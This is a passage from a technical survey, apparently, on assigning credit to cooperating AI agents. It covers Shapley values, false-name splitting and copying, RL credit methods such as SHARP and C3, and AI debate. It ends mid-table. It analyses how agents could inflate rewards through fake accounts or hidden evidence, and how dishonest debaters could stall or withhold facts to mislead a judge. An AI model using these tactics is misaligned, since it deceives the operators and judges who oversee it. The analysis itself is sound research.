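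The Shapley value gives agents less incentive to look for evidence than leave-one-out credit does. In the XOR pair, an agent that looks alone still earns nothing, so it is still an equilibrium for neither to look. When both look, Alice earns half as much as she would under leave-one-out credit. If looking reduces her payoff by 0.3 bits, she will look only if she thinks Bob is at least 60% likely to look, compared with 30% under leave-one-out credit.

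However, the smaller share prevents the wasteful checks that leave-one-out credit can encourage in the AND pair. Under the Shapley value, an agent that expects its partner to check will check too only if its cost is below 0.406 bits, which is exactly when checking both servers is worthwhile. This match depends on the two agents having equal costs.

### Whether a subgroup would do better alone

Agents with different owners may leave the team and sell their evidence separately. A division of v(N) is in the core if it gives every group of agents at least what that group's evidence is worth on its own, so that no group has a reason to leave.

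With complements, the Shapley value is always in the core. In any order of arrival, outsiders who arrive before a member of a group can only raise what that member adds, so the group's payments total at least the value of its own evidence. Since this is true in every order, it is also true of the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value. Strass (2024), in *Cooperative Games*, starts from the payments in a single order to prove that the core isn't empty.

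Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that when contributions are complements, the Shapley value is the centre of gravity of the core's corner points. In the AND pair, the core runs from 0.311 bits for Alice and 0.500 for Bob to the reverse, and the Shapley value is the midpoint. In the XOR pair, neither agent can earn anything alone, so the core contains every possible split of the bit, including one that gives Alice everything. Stability therefore does little to settle which split is fair here, where fairness is hardest to judge.

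Chen and Waggoner proved that independent signals are complements under the log score, so the guarantee covers any team whose members hold independent evidence. It doesn't cover substitutes such as the two sensors, each of which is worth 0.119 bits alone but gets only 0.109. No division could give both sensors 0.119 bits, because together they are worth less than twice that.

The Shapley value can also fall outside the core when the evidence includes both complements and substitutes. In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues analyze a game with the same structure as the one with the spare delivery record, and find that the only division in the core gives everything to the agent in Alice's position. Under the Shapley value, Alice and Bob get 5/6 between them, but they could leave Carol out and share the whole value. Carol could offer Alice the same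 arrangement without Bob, and competition between the two holders of the record would drive their price to zero.

Even with complements, the core guarantee holds only on average. When both servers in the AND pair are up, each agent gets 0.208 bits for a report that would have earned 0.415 alone. An agent that has already found its server up might therefore prefer to be paid alone. Conitzer proves that once the agents have their evidence, the forecasts for the different subsets can be any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so no comparable guarantee holds on every occasion.

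### Splitting and copying

The axioms take the list of agents as given, but an agent with several accounts can change the list. The table shows how this affects the payments in the connector case, where the answer is worth 1.

| What the agents do | Their share before | Their share after |
|---|---|---|
| Bob splits the delivery record between two accounts | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bob submits the whole record from two accounts | 1/2 | 1/3 |
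| Bob and Carol, who have the same record, pose as one agent | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| One of two agents who both know the full answer submits it twice | 1/2 | 2/3 |

An agent can gain by splitting its evidence across accounts when every part is necessary. Suppose the delivery record gives only a part number, and Bob also has the catalogue page that shows which connector that number refers to. If he submits them from separate accounts, the team appears to have three indispensable members, and each gets 1/3. Bob collects 2/3 and Alice's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The operator still pays 1 in total, so Bob's gain comes entirely from Alice. Under leave-one-out credit, it would come from the operator, because each of the three accounts would earn a full bit.

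Yokoo and colleagues use this structure to prove that no rule can treat symmetric agents equally, pay out exactly the full value and make splitting unprofitable all at once. The first two conditions give each agent 1/2 when two are indispensable and 1/3 when three are, so one of two agents can raise its total payment from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting in two.

In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) calculate the gain from splitting in larger teams. If one of n indispensable agents splits into k accounts, its share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). In a team of ten, an agent can raise its share from 10% to 53% by using ten accounts. Each new account adds less than the one before, so even a small charge per account limits how many an agent will open. With two agents and a charge of 0.06 for each extra account, Bob would stop at three accounts.

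Copying has a different effect. Only the copy that arrives first can add anything, and the first of two copies tends to arrive early, when few others are present. Han and colleagues give the exact change in pay when an agent submits its evidence twice:

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / (n + 1)!] × (n − 1 − 2|S|) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The middle factor is positive for groups with fewer than half of the other agents and negative for groups with more than half, so copying raises the weight on small groups and lowers it on large ones. Han and colleagues prove that copying never lowers an agent's total reward when the evidence consists of substitutes. With complements, the same formula shows that copying lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. One extra copy raises a sensor's total reward from 0.109 bits to 0.113, but lowers an AND agent's from 0.406 to 0.374 and an XOR agent's from 1/2 to 1/3. As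 the number of copies grows, the total approaches the value of the evidence alone, which is 0.119 bits for the sensor, 0.311 for the AND agent and zero for the XOR agent.

Two agents who have the same complementary evidence suffer the same loss even though neither copied the other. They can recover it by posing as one agent, or by having one stay silent and splitting the other's reward.

Many papers on markets for training data focus on copying, because sellers' data often overlap. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example in which two sellers get 1/2 each, but if one also sells a copy of its data, that seller gets 2/3 in total. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) changes how the market values a set of data. In its experiment, one party has images of the digits 0 and 8, while the other has 2 and 8 and adds up to four copies of its data.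 When value is measured by the trained model's accuracy, the copier's combined share grows with the number of copies. Under the new measure, the two parties' shares stay equal.

For complementary evidence, splitting is a greater danger than copying, and protecting against copying can make splitting worse. Leave-one-out credit makes copies worthless but doubles the pay of an agent that splits a necessary piece in two. Han and colleagues advise putting more weight on medium-sized and large groups to discourage copying, but in large groups an indispensable fragment looks just as valuable as the whole piece.

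The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights every group equally, discourages both copying and splitting evidence. If the operator uses it for the XOR pair, an agent's total pay stays the same when it copies its evidence once or splits a necessary piece in two, and falls from 1/2 to 3/8 when it splits the piece in three. But the payments no longer add up to the value of the answer. Each of ten indispensable agents would get 1/512, so together they would receive less than 2% of what their evidence is worth. If the operator scales the payments up to the full value, the agents get equal shares again, and an agent can again earn more by splitting its evidence.

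### Defences against false names

Yokoo and colleagues suggest calculating the Shapley value for pieces of evidence instead of agents, then paying each agent for the pieces it submits. An agent's total payment then stays the same however many accounts it uses to submit them. In the example with the part number and the catalogue page, Bob gets 2/3 whether he uses one account or two.

But agents may now gain by hiding evidence. An agent with two interchangeable pieces, either of which completes Alice's, gets 1/6 for each if it reports both, or 1/3 in total. If it reports only one, it gets 1/2.

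Ohta and colleagues prove that no rule can pay out exactly the full value of the evidence, give nothing for useless pieces and remove every reason to hide evidence. Suppose there are four pieces of evidence, and the question can be answered with a and b or with c and d. If agents report only a, b and d, then d is useless, and a and b should share the full value of 1. An agent that has a, b and c could therefore collect 1 by hiding c. To make hiding unprofitable, the operator must pay at least 1 for a, b and c together when all four pieces are reported. The same argument applies to any three of the four pieces, so the four payments must add up to at least 4/3, which is more than the full value of 1.

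Their own rule gives up part of the second aim. The operator first calculates the Shapley value of every piece of evidence that anyone might have. When agents report only some of these pieces, the operator divides the value of what they report in the same proportions. For Alice's piece and the two interchangeable ones, the proportions are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The other agent gets 1/3 if it reports both of its pieces, but only 1/5 if it hides one. However, a piece can earn money even when it adds nothing to the others reported.

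The rule assumes that no piece has value alone, which is true of the XOR pair but not the AND pair. It also requires a complete list of possible pieces and a way to catch agents that claim to have evidence they don't. An operator who accepts free text from language-model agents has no such list.

Burnat and Davidson propose a more practical defence. The operator groups submissions that appear to be the same evidence, based on signs such as matching text or a common source, and replaces each group with a single representative. It then calculates the Shapley value for each group and divides that group's payment among the accounts in it. An agent gains nothing from using false names, provided that doing so doesn't change the groups or their representatives and that extra accounts don't raise the agent's share within a group.

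Burnat and Davidson tested the method on a simulated market in which eight sellers each supplied 60 examples to train a classifier. Each number is the factor by which a manipulation multiplied a seller's pay, averaged over 50 runs.

| Manipulation | Ordinary Shapley value | Grouping by similarity | Grouping by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Duplicate data and split accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

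Grouping by similarity stopped the gain from duplicates but not the gain from a pure split, because the parts had no examples in common. With a looser standard of similarity, the gain from splitting rose to 1.84, because the method began to group the data of unrelated sellers. Complementary evidence is likely to pose the same difficulty. A part number and a catalogue page don't look alike, and an operator that merged evidence from different accounts because it fits together would also merge Alice's with Bob's. To tell one agent with several accounts from separate agents, the operator has to know who controls the accounts. An operator that runs all the agents itself already knows this, but an open market needs identity checks to find out.

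### Calculating and sampling the value

With n agents, calculating the Shapley value exactly requires the value of all 2ⁿ subsets of their evidence, which is 1,024 subsets for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (Chan, Kuang and Xue, 2024) notes that the exact problem is #P-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method, and most computer scientists doubt there is one.

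The usual shortcut is to draw orders at random, work out the sequential payments in each, and average them. An order needs only n + 1 forecasts. The number of orders needed depends on how an agent's largest possible contribution compares with its Shapley value. If the first is Γ times the second, then

(2Γ / ε²) × ln(1/δ)

orders are enough to ensure that the agent gets at least a fraction 1 − ε of its Shapley value with probability 1 − δ.

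With complements, Γ is at most n, because an agent adds the most when it arrives last, which happens in one of every n orders. Γ equals n when every agent is indispensable, since an agent then earns the full value if it arrives last and nothing otherwise. For ten such agents, sampling about 6,000 orders guarantees that a given agent gets at least 90% of its share with 95% probability. Valuing all 1,024 subsets would take less computation. With only 20 sampled orders, a given agent has a 12% chance of never arriving last and so receiving no reward, even though the team needs its evidence.

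Sampling subsets instead of orders would be worse here. If the operator includes each of the other nine agents with probability 1/2, it will draw the one group to which the tenth agent adds something only once in 512 tries on average. But in every random order, some agent completes the answer.

The number of orders needed can depend more on the size of the groups that have to combine than on the size of the team. Chan and colleagues consider games in which each group adds a fixed value once all its members are present. In these games, Γ is at most the size of the largest such group. If all the value comes from pairs, about 1,200 orders give the same guarantee for each agent, whether the team has ten members or a thousand.

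Sampling can become impractical when complements and substitutes are mixed. In the worst case that Chan and colleagues construct, the answer needs every member of one group, which makes up just under half of the team, plus any one of the remaining agents. With 20 agents, each of those remaining agents can add the full value, but its Shapley value is only about one part in 1.8 million. The operator would need many millions of orders to estimate such a small share accurately in percentage terms, although the money at stake is negligible. *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* (Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues, 2012) proves that an efficient approximation that is accurate in percentage terms requires the agents to be complements and extra members never to lower a group's value.

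An operator who only wants to give honest agents the right expected pay can use a single random order. The agents report before the order is drawn, each one's average pay is its Shapley value, and the payments always add up to the correct total. But what an agent gets on any one task depends on chance. In the XOR pair, a coin flip decides which agent is paid for the whole bit and which gets nothing. Averaging over more orders helps if the agents dislike risk or the operator wants to know what each one contributed on a particular task.

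Agents also have to trust that the order is drawn fairly. If no neutral operator exists, each agent can commit to a secret shuffle of the team, and the group can combine the shuffles once everyone has revealed theirs. Chan and colleagues show that the other agents can cheat an honest one by waiting for it to reveal its shuffle, after which one of them refuses to reveal its own. With the right preparation, this always puts the honest agent first, the worst position when the agents' evidence is complementary. Everyone can see the refusal, though, so if the cheats refuse only a limited number of times, the group can reduce the damage by averaging over more orders.

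### Measuring synergy between agents

The Shapley value gives one number per agent, which can't show how the agents' evidence fits together. Two agents get 1/2 each whether they hold an XOR pair, each know the answer to an unrelated half of the question, or both know the full answer. An operator that drops one agent to save money would lose all the value with the XOR pair, half when the halves are unrelated, and none when both agents know the full answer.

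An interaction index measures this directly. For two agents i and j, the Shapley interaction index is

I(i, j) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that contains neither agent. The second bracket is how much more agent i adds when j is also there. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes, and the weights average it over all the groups the two could join. With only two agents, the index is the value of both signals minus their separate values.

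| Evidence | Each agent's Shapley value | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| XOR pair | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unrelated halves | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same decisive fact twice | 0.5 | −1 |
| AND pair | 0.406 | 0.189 |
| Two 70% sensors | 0.109 | −0.019 |

With Alice's order and two copies of the delivery record, the index is 1/2 for Alice and Bob, 1/2 for Alice and Carol, and −1/2 for Bob and Carol. The operator can see from this that Bob and Carol are partly interchangeable and that both complement Alice. The operator might otherwise conclude from Bob and Carol's Shapley values of 1/6 each that the team could do without both.

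An index for pairs can still mislead when the evidence combines in larger groups. If the event is that an odd number of three fair bits equal 1, every pair has an index of 1/2, although no pair of bits gives any information about the event. The dividends show that the value arises only when all three agents' evidence is combined, because each pair's dividend is zero and the dividend for all three agents is 1. The operator can calculate the indices and dividends from the same 2ⁿ values needed for the exact Shapley value, but sampled orders alone may not include enough of the relevant groups.

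## Crediting individual agents when a team is trained by reinforcement learning

The payment rules so far assume that agents know the terms and can predict how their choices will affect their pay. Developers can also use these quantities as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and the training algorithm makes the behavior that earned high rewards more likely. These rewards aren't money, so the developer doesn't overpay when leave-one-out credit adds up to more than the answer is worth. But rewards shape behavior only through outcomes that occur during training.

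Suppose each of the two connector agents finds its fact in one attempt out of ten, independently of the other. An agent that understood how it is rewarded could work out that the two facts are valuable together. But in training, Alice's successes earn leave-one-out credit only when Bob also succeeds, which is one time in ten. The other nine times, she gets the same reward as if she had missed the order. If the answer needed three such facts, only one success in a hundred would earn credit.

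Many developers train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. With eight attempts per group, 92% of groups would contain no attempt in which both agents succeed. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so the model learns nothing from it.

Deducting reward for lookups can make training harmful. Suppose lookups always work, but each agent looks only a tenth of the time, and each lookup deducts 0.3 from the agent's reward for an answer worth 1. The 30% threshold, which applied to what Alice believed about Bob when the reward was a payment, now applies to how often Bob actually looks. Because 10% is below that threshold, training makes both agents look even less and moves the team toward the equilibrium in which nobody looks.

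### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Researchers faced this problem long before language models. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described difference rewards in 2001. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if a fixed default had replaced that agent's action, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trace Is the State*. If the default is to do nothing, the difference reward is leave-one-out credit.

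The subtraction removes noise. Suppose ten agents each complete a separate subtask, worth 1, half the time. A shared reward has a variance of 2.5, mostly from the other nine agents' results, while the difference reward depends only on the agent's own subtask and has a variance of 0.25. Both rewards push the agent in the same direction on average, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on what the agent did. But the agent needs fewer attempts to learn that direction from the difference reward.

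With an XOR pair there is no noise to remove, because leave-one-out credit and the shared reward are the same.

COMA, the method in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), replaces the fixed default with the agent's own usual behavior. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and credits action a with

Q(a, others) − Σ π(a′) Q(a′, others),

where Q is the predicted team reward, π(a′) is the probability that the agent would have chosen a′, and the sum runs over all its possible actions. A second model, called a critic, supplies the predictions. If Bob has looked and Alice looks 10% of the time, her average is 0.1, so she gets +0.9 for looking and −0.1 for not looking. If Bob hasn't looked, she gets zero either way. COMA also has to list every possible action, which works for a game character with a few moves but not for an agent that writes whole messages.

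### Supplying the missing partners

D++, which Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues introduced in 2016, directly addresses the problem of absent partners. They designed it for tightly coupled tasks, in which several agents must act together before the team earns any reward. In the standard test, rovers explore an area and earn a reward only when enough of them observe the same point of interest. Researchers still use tightly coupled rover tasks to test learning from rare rewards, as in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026).

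D++ computes what the team would have earned with n extra copies of an agent, subtracts what the team actually earned, and divides the difference by n. Suppose a team has five rovers, a point of interest is worth 1 only if three rovers observe it, and one rover arrives alone.

1. D++ first computes the rover's ordinary difference reward. This is zero, because the team earns nothing with or without the rover.
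2. It then adds as many copies as there are other agents, in this case four. The team's reward rises from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.25 per copy. If this were no better than the difference reward, the rover would just get the difference reward.
3. Since it is better, D++ starts again with one copy and adds more until the gain per copy rises. One copy gains nothing. Two copies complete the group of three and gain 1, or 0.5 each.
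4. The rover gets 0.5 for reaching the point, even though the real team earned nothing.

Once three real rovers observe the point, extra copies add nothing and each rover gets its difference reward of 1.

Adding copies of Alice doesn't solve the connector case, because a second Alice would bring the same order. The trainer would have to supply the delivery record, which requires knowing what is missing. This is realistic for training tasks like those of Park and colleagues, where the developer already knows the minimal set of decisive facts. The developer could insert Bob's fact into a copy of the run and check whether the team then gets the right answer. Alice would earn credit every time she found and passed on the order, instead of one time in ten. This extension is inferred from D++, and the language-model methods below don't use it. The trainer would have to stop doing this at some point,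 because it rewards Alice for an order that nobody uses.

### SHARP

SHARP, described in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner that divides a question into subtasks and workers that search the web or run code to complete them. The planner and workers are the same model with different instructions. Each agent's reward has three terms:

- Accuracy: 1 if the team's final answer is right and 0 otherwise, given in full to every agent.
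- Marginal credit: for a worker, the team's accuracy minus its accuracy when the worker's contribution is hidden. For the planner, this is a constant times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.
- Tool use: the share of an agent's tool calls that were valid, or a similar score.

The weights are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

The method computes leave-one-out credit, although its name stands for "Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy" and the paper gives the Shapley formula. It never removes the planner, and it evaluates only the whole team and the team without one worker, whereas the Shapley value also depends on the smaller groups.

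When workers have complementary evidence and the team fails if any one of them is removed, each worker's marginal credit equals the accuracy reward, so the two terms add up to 1.8 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. SHARP then subtracts the average reward in a group of attempts and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the doubling. By this calculation, SHARP trains such a team almost exactly as a shared reward would, except that the tool score has half the relative weight.

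If two workers return the same decisive fact, each gets zero marginal credit, whereas the Shapley value would give them half each. The planner also gets zero, though it would have earned credit if it had sent only one of them. SHARP therefore discourages duplicate work, which is consistent with a drop in the text the trained system generates per question, from about 9,100 tokens to 8,300.

On four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP scored 32.56 on average. The best multi-agent baseline, MATPO, which gives all agents the same accuracy reward, scored 30.81, and the best single-agent baseline, trained with GRPO, scored 27.89. SHARP's gains over these two baselines are 5.7% and 16.7%. The paper's headline gains are larger, at 14.05% over multi-agent baselines and 23.66% over single-agent ones, because they are measured against the average of several baselines of each kind.

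The paper also tests the planner's and workers' credits separately on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts in sequence.

| Marginal credit for | MuSiQue accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.00% |
| Planner only | 47.60% |
| Workers only | 48.00% |
| Planner and workers | 50.76% |

The two credits together seem to help more than the sum of their separate effects. But the test set has only 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance, and even the largest is uncertain. Computing the credits roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

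After training, 12.96% of worker calls had positive marginal credit and 4.40% had negative credit, which leaves about 83% with none. The paper suggests that many of these calls were redundant or neutral. Some may have been useful, though, because a worker can't get positive credit when the team's answer is wrong, even if that worker found one essential fact and another worker missed a different one. MuSiQue questions probably involve complementary facts, but the experiments don't isolate those cases or show whether SHARP handles them better than a shared reward.

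### Replaying a run with a different message

C3, a method by Chen, Sun and colleagues, credits individual messages. It goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, has the same model write several alternatives, and lets the later agents finish the run from each one. A message's credit is the average final reward after it minus the average after the alternatives. This resembles COMA's comparison, but C3 samples the possible actions instead of listing them, and finds their consequences by running them instead of predicting them. Every agent takes part in every run, so C3 doesn't evaluate smaller groups.

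Suppose Alice writes first, and one of her possible messages includes the customer's order while another omits it. Bob finds the delivery record a tenth of the time, and the team earns 1 if it has both the order and the record, and 0 otherwise. Including the order therefore raises the team's expected reward by 0.1. With four continuations of each message, there is a 34% chance of seeing any difference in reward between the two messages. More continuations would measure the 0.1 more precisely but wouldn't increase it. Supplying the delivery record, in the spirit of D++, would raise it to 1.

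C3's estimates are correct on average if the written record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. A web page that changes between runs breaks this condition, unless the system stores the original page. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that giving a model the same text again doesn't necessarily restore the internal state it had when it first wrote that text. Chen, Sun and colleagues reply that the resulting errors are close to zero on average.

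One test measured how well C3 ranks alternative messages in a two-agent team that solves math problems. The reference ranking came from 16 fresh continuations of each message. C3, with four continuations, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference, where 1 means an identical order. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and a second set of 16 continuations reached 0.73.

The ranking becomes less reliable when the first message has little effect on the result. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the continuations in half and compared the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.64 for the first message in the two-agent team but 0.01 in a chain of ten agents, where the first agent merely restated the problem.

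With answers limited to 512 tokens, training with C3 raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, a method that gives every message in a run the same score. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model scored 88.5% before training and 89.5% after training with C3. Much of the gain in the first test may therefore have come from learning to fit solutions within 512 tokens.

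None of these tasks required complementary evidence, since every agent could read the whole problem. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the connector case, with a replay method that credits agents for acquiring, communicating and using evidence. Some training cases look identical at first but require different actions, so no fixed rule solves them all without more information. A query earns credit if the uncertainty it resolves improves the later reward by more than the query costs. The method uses these credits to improve the agents' prompts and leaves the models unchanged.

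### What it means for an agent to be absent

In a forecasting model, removing an agent means removing its signal. A language-model agent also chooses where to look, writes messages that others react to, and may hold evidence that another agent could find. "The team without Bob" can therefore mean several things, and Bob's credit depends on which one is used.

Suppose the team always answers correctly if it has both the order and the delivery record, and otherwise guesses correctly half the time. Alice has supplied the order, and Bob has just sent the record. Bob's credit is the team's success rate with his message minus its success rate with the replacement message.

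| What replaces Bob's message | Success rate | Bob's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody else can open the record | 50% | 0.50 |
| Nothing, but Alice can open the record herself | 100% | 0 |
| A message from an older model that finds the record 80% of the time | 90% | 0.10 |
| A new message from Bob, who finds the record half the time | 75% | 0.25 |

The first row measures the value of the evidence, and the others measure how much the team depends on Bob to provide it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, makes the general point that changing the default action or the model that continues the run changes the quantity being estimated.

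To assign credit to a worker, SHARP hides the worker's reply from the planner and has the planner answer anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a worker reported that 92% of the world's Jews in 1931 were Ashkenazi. When this reply was hidden, the planner noted that the tool's response had been masked and answered 85% from memory. The worker got positive credit, but it would have got none if the planner had remembered the right figure.

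In another example, the team was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the team answered accordingly. When the worker's reply was hidden, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which matched the benchmark's answer. The worker therefore got negative credit for giving the more accurate answer.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also removes one agent while keeping the others fixed, which takes less computation than evaluating every group. Chen, Sun and colleagues describe its main case as a chain of two agents, in which the second answers again without the first agent's message. They warn that this measures the value of having the first agent at all, while C3 measures the value of the agent's message compared with another it might have written.

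They also tested removal by deleting the first agent's message in a three-agent math team on 150 problems. In the half of the problems where the message most influenced the final answer, deletion lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point on average, although the effect on individual problems was often much larger. Replacing the message with an uninformative placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference. Both results may be specific to teams whose later agents can read the whole problem. When evidence is split among agents, deletion could remove a fact that no other agent has, and a placeholder could alert the others that something is missing.

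Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose calculating actual Shapley values in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* The trainer evaluates every group of agents, or samples random orderings of the agents if there are too many groups. To evaluate a group, it replays the original run until the first turn of an agent outside the group. From then on, the agents in the group write new messages, while each agent outside it does nothing, has its output hidden, or is replaced by a fixed older model.

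The choice of stand-in also affects the total of the agents' credits. Yang and colleagues state that the credits add up to the team's score, but Shapley values add up to that score minus the score of the empty group, which in this method is a team made up entirely of stand-ins. If such a team guesses correctly half the time, the credits for a correct answer total 0.5 rather than 1.

The proposal then divides each agent's credit among its messages. A judge labels each message +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it furthers the agent's overall contribution, and messages with above-average labels get a larger share. For example, if an agent with a credit of 0.5 sent one message labelled +1 and another labelled 0, the strongest permitted weighting would give them 0.375 and 0.125. When the team fails, the trainer instead looks for the first harmful message and teaches the model to prefer a better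 alternative. Yang and colleagues report no experiments, so the proposal is untested, including on complementary evidence.

### Negotiated shares

Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the Shapley value to guide negotiation rather than training. In *Shapley-Coop*, language-model agents with separate goals propose payments to one another, first to secure cooperation and then to divide the proceeds. In one example, an agent in an escape room loses 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. The Shapley value gives each agent half of the net gain of 9, so the agent that escapes pays the other 5.5.

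The agents in this example take complementary actions, but they don't hold complementary evidence. Both know the rules, and neither has a private fact that the other needs. Hua and colleagues also test the method in a battle game and a software-development simulation, and report that it improves cooperation and divides rewards more fairly.

The formula for the final division, however, gives leave-one-out credit rather than the Shapley value, because it averages an agent's contribution over all groups but uses the contribution to the full team every time. If each agent could earn nothing alone in the escape room, the formula would assign 9 to each, for a total of twice the amount available, and the agents would have to settle the difference by bargaining. Each agent also has to estimate what the others would have achieved without it by using a record of the completed task, rather than by running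 the smaller group.

### Reading credit from a single transcript

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) try to assign credit without rerunning the team. A language model reads the transcript of one run and traces each scored part of the answer back to the statements that support it. These links produce a logical formula for which groups of agents would have been sufficient, and the method computes Shapley values from that formula. The method represents removing an agent by deleting its links, so it doesn't test what a smaller team would actually do.

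The approach represents complementary evidence directly. In a medical example, a diagnosis worth 10 points can come either from agents A and B together or from agent C alone. For the diagnosis, A and B get 1.67 points each and C gets 6.67. A prescription worth 20 points needs A, B and D, who get 6.67 points each. If the transcript shows that an answer relies on Alice's order and Bob's record, Alice and Bob each get half the credit.

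Jiang and colleagues compared their method with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, using teams of three agents. The method's rankings had a correlation of 0.814 with the Shapley rankings, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out credit. It needed about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. However, the agents worked on separate subproblems by design, so they didn't have to combine complementary evidence.

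One of its cases shows the opposite. Agents A and B had Shapley values of 3 and 11, but leave-one-out credits of 0 and 8. These figures fit a case in which only B could earn 8 of the points and either agent could earn the other 6. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to cooperation, but leave-one-out credits add up to less than the team's total when contributions overlap and to more when they complement each other.

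They also checked whether the links in the map were real. For 160 links, they removed all the supporting statements from an agent's context and had it write its message again. The conclusion still appeared 2% of the time, compared with 96% when they rewrote the context but kept its content. This is good evidence that the supporting statements mattered as a group. But 118 of the links had more than one supporting statement, and because the test removed them all at once, it can't distinguish an XOR pair, where both statements are necessary, from two statements that would each have been enough.

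## Debates among several AI agents

A developer can also set AI agents against each other. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question. The judge is usually a human who would struggle to settle the question alone. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors, so that the more convincing answer is also the right one.

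Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model the usual reward. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a wrong delivery, and the judge ends the debate with a belief b. If the answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater receives

|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the second receives the negative of that. If one debater answers 1, the other answers 0 and the judge ends at 80%, the payments are +0.6 and −0.6. They always add up to zero, so the game is "zero-sum".

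Under this reward, complementary evidence causes no problem if one debater has all the pieces its side needs and enough time to present them. Suppose a debater has both the customer's order and the delivery record. Posting the order leaves the judge at 50%, and posting the record then makes the judge certain. The order's lack of immediate effect doesn't reduce the debater's reward, which depends on the judge's final belief and isn't shared with a teammate. Problems arise when a debater runs out of turns or when different debaters hold the pieces.

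### Running out of turns

Kovařík and Carey analyze "feature debates", in which both debaters know every relevant fact and each reveals one fact per round for N rounds. The debaters don't lie, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. The judge has the correct prior and updates correctly on the 2N facts it sees, but ignores that the debaters chose them strategically.

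Kovařík and Carey prove that the debate leads to the right answer if the answer depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal all of them alone and the opponent can't prevent it. But if the answer depends on N + 1 facts, the error can be 1, the largest possible, in the worst case. For some questions, it is 1/2 on average.

The XOR pair shows why. In a one-round debate, the judge sees two facts, enough to answer the question, but each debater chooses only one. Neither can present the whole proof alone, so if one reveals the order, the other can reveal something irrelevant and leave the judge at 50%. Because both debaters can foresee this, their best answer is 50%, even though both know whether the delivery was wrong.

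AND questions, which ask whether several conditions all hold, favor the debater arguing that they don't. To prove an outage that requires ten servers to be down, a debater needs ten facts, while its opponent only has to avoid helping. In the worst case, each condition is so unlikely in advance that the judge rules out the outage until it has seen all ten facts. If the debate is one round too short, the judge ends up certain of the wrong answer.

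The judge's belief can also swing back and forth. Suppose the debate is about whether an odd number of three independent bits equal 1, where each has a 10% chance of being 1 and all three are 1. As the debaters reveal the bits one by one, the judge's belief that the number is odd goes from 24% to 82%, then to 10%, and finally to 100%. If the debate stops early, the last speaker wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether reversing the order of the speakers changes their rewards a lot. If it does, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth.

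A dishonest debater can use complements to stall. It reveals a fact that seems to defeat the opponent's case, and the opponent must use a turn to reveal a second fact that answers it. For example, one debater might show that the customer changed the order, and the other has to show that the customer changed it back. In a harder case, each objection takes several facts to answer.

Debate is easier when pieces of evidence are connected only through the answer, like the readings of two sensors with independent errors. Each fact then shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has seen, so the order of speaking doesn't matter and each debater presents its strongest facts. If the strongest come first, the judge can stop as soon as the losing side can no longer catch up.

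### When teammates each hold half of the proof

Now suppose there are three debaters. Alice knows what the customer ordered, Bob knows what arrived, and both have to argue that the delivery was wrong. Carol has no evidence and argues that it was right. They speak in that order. The judge starts at 50% and updates only on the facts it sees.

The operator could reward each debater for how far each of its own messages moves the judge's belief toward its side. Or it could base the reward on the final verdict, using the total movement toward the debater's side by the end of the debate.

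Alice's order leaves the judge at 50%, but Bob can use it to tell whether his record will help. If the delivery was wrong, he posts the record and the judge moves to 100%. If the delivery was right, the record would prove Carol's case, so he withholds it and the judge stays at 50%. The table gives the payments in percentage points.

| Payment rule | Delivery | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
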